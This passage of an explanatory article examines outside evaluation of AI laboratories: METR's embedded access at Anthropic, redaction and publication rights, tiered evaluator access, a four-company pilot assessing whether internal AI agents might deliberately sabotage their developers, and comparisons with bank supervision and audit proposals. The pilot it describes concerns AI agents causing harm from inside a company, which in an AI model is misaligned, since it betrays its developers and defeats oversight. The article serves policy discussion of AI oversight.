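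Accounts differ on whether those categories limit what METR can see or what it can publish. Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the basic design of a model) as off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, lists the same three as material Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. If METR can't see customer data, it can check how Anthropic's models behave for customers only through what the company passes on. If it can see the data but not publish it, it can still tell readers whether anything was wrong.

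Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | Nobody named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

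SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so a favourable review would prove little if readers didn't know whether Anthropic would also have allowed an unfavourable one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the review.

These terms came out of a negotiation. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing for their trade secrets, were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. In private, employees may tell an evaluator things they wouldn't say in front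 of their manager, for the same reasons potential whistleblowers stay quiet.

### From four companies to one

Disputes over redaction had been much smaller in METR's earlier projects. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report with METR, which judged the redactions justified on balance.

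Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts about the process, says METR tested internal models, could read their chains of thought, and then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public report but had no editorial control over the rest. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had held back nothing else important to its conclusions.

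With four participants, METR could compare companies and depended less on any one company's goodwill. But one month spread over four companies allowed much less depth than eleven weeks at one.

The companies had a similar right to withhold evidence in the pilot and in the acceleration assessment, but they withheld far more from readers in the second. The subject probably explains most of the difference. A company gives little away by letting an evaluator describe how its agents might misbehave, but its rivals would most like to know how it improves its models so quickly. Redaction rights that seem harmless in one review can therefore hide most of the evidence in another.

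### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its scheme with banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Both arrangements give inspectors daily access, so they can follow up an odd remark at lunch or look at a record before anyone has had time to tidy it up for an inspection.

Unlike a bank examiner, METR has only the access that Anthropic grants it and can't order the company to do anything. A bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank can't choose her or send her away. She has a legal right to its records, and her agency can order it to change its practices. METR does have one advantage, which is that it can publish its findings and so use publicity as a sanction. American bank supervisors normally keep their examination reports confidential.

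Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that the scheme is large enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of practice, while six people with an employee's access will spend most of their time just keeping up with the reading. This is a vendor's opinion rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with log review, where even a good monitor produces far more flags than a few people can read. A small team would do best to choose some of what it reads at random, so that what it misses isn't determined by Anthropic or by its own habits.

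More examiners would not guarantee better results. In 2017 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, reviewed its own work at Wells Fargo, where staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. It found that its examiners had known about hundreds of whistleblower complaints in 2010 but that the agency had not acted in time, even though the examiners had legal powers and years of access. OpenAI's responders also failed to act on a warning when they saw the alert of 27 June and let the tests continue.

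Resident examiners may also grow too close to the people they examine. Olken suggested rotating auditors in Java for this reason. METR's six evaluators share an office with Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. That should produce better information, but it could also make it harder for the evaluators to write something that would hurt the staff.

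### Unpaid but dependent

METR is funded by donations and does not charge the companies it assesses. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens for using their models. At Anthropic, it used the tokens mostly to analyse data.

METR still depends on companies to invite it, as it did at OpenAI, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Gujarat's reform assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, but METR's inspections have no similar arrangement. Reuters reports that experts question the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them.

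Randomly assigning evaluators, as Gujarat did with its auditors, would be hard at present because very few organisations can assess a leading AI laboratory, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that knew how to measure smoke. A lottery among two or three candidates would still prevent a company from picking the most lenient one, but it would do little for an evaluator who feared losing access to every laboratory.

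People can also move between the two sides. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. That was a sensible way to handle one case, but the general problem remains. AI companies would like to hire the people best qualified to inspect them, and an evaluator may be thinking about such a job long before she is offered one.

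Commercial evaluators have more obvious ties to the companies they evaluate. Anthropic is working on an arrangement for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, to test its models and assess whether they behave as intended. Accenture is also a business partner of Anthropic's and helps its own clients use Claude, so a damaging report from Faculty could cost Accenture money. Faculty might still do careful technical work, but a reader would have more reason to ask for a second measurement than if the evaluator had no commercial interest in the result.

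### Moving beyond invitations

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a way to make such differences visible. Independent auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify what leading AI developers claim about safety and security. Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels. The lowest covers audits of limited duration, and the highest requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

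This kind of label would help readers of METR's work. The acceleration assessment had deep access, but it lasted eleven weeks and relied on data that Anthropic supplied. The embedded evaluators' work is closer to continuous verification. Neither arrangement seems designed to catch a company that falsifies its own records. That would require tests that evaluators run themselves and logs that the company can't edit.

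US government policy has so far relied on the companies' consent. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A signatory that hired a lenient auditor, or none, would risk some embarrassment but no penalty.

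To address the missing evidence more directly, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report, an idea thezvi endorses. Legislators and their staff could then ask other experts to examine the evidence without publishing it, so rivals could not learn from it and METR would no longer be the only outside organisation vouching for it. Congress would have to keep the material secret and find experts who could interpret it, and most such experts work for AI companies or depend on them for access.
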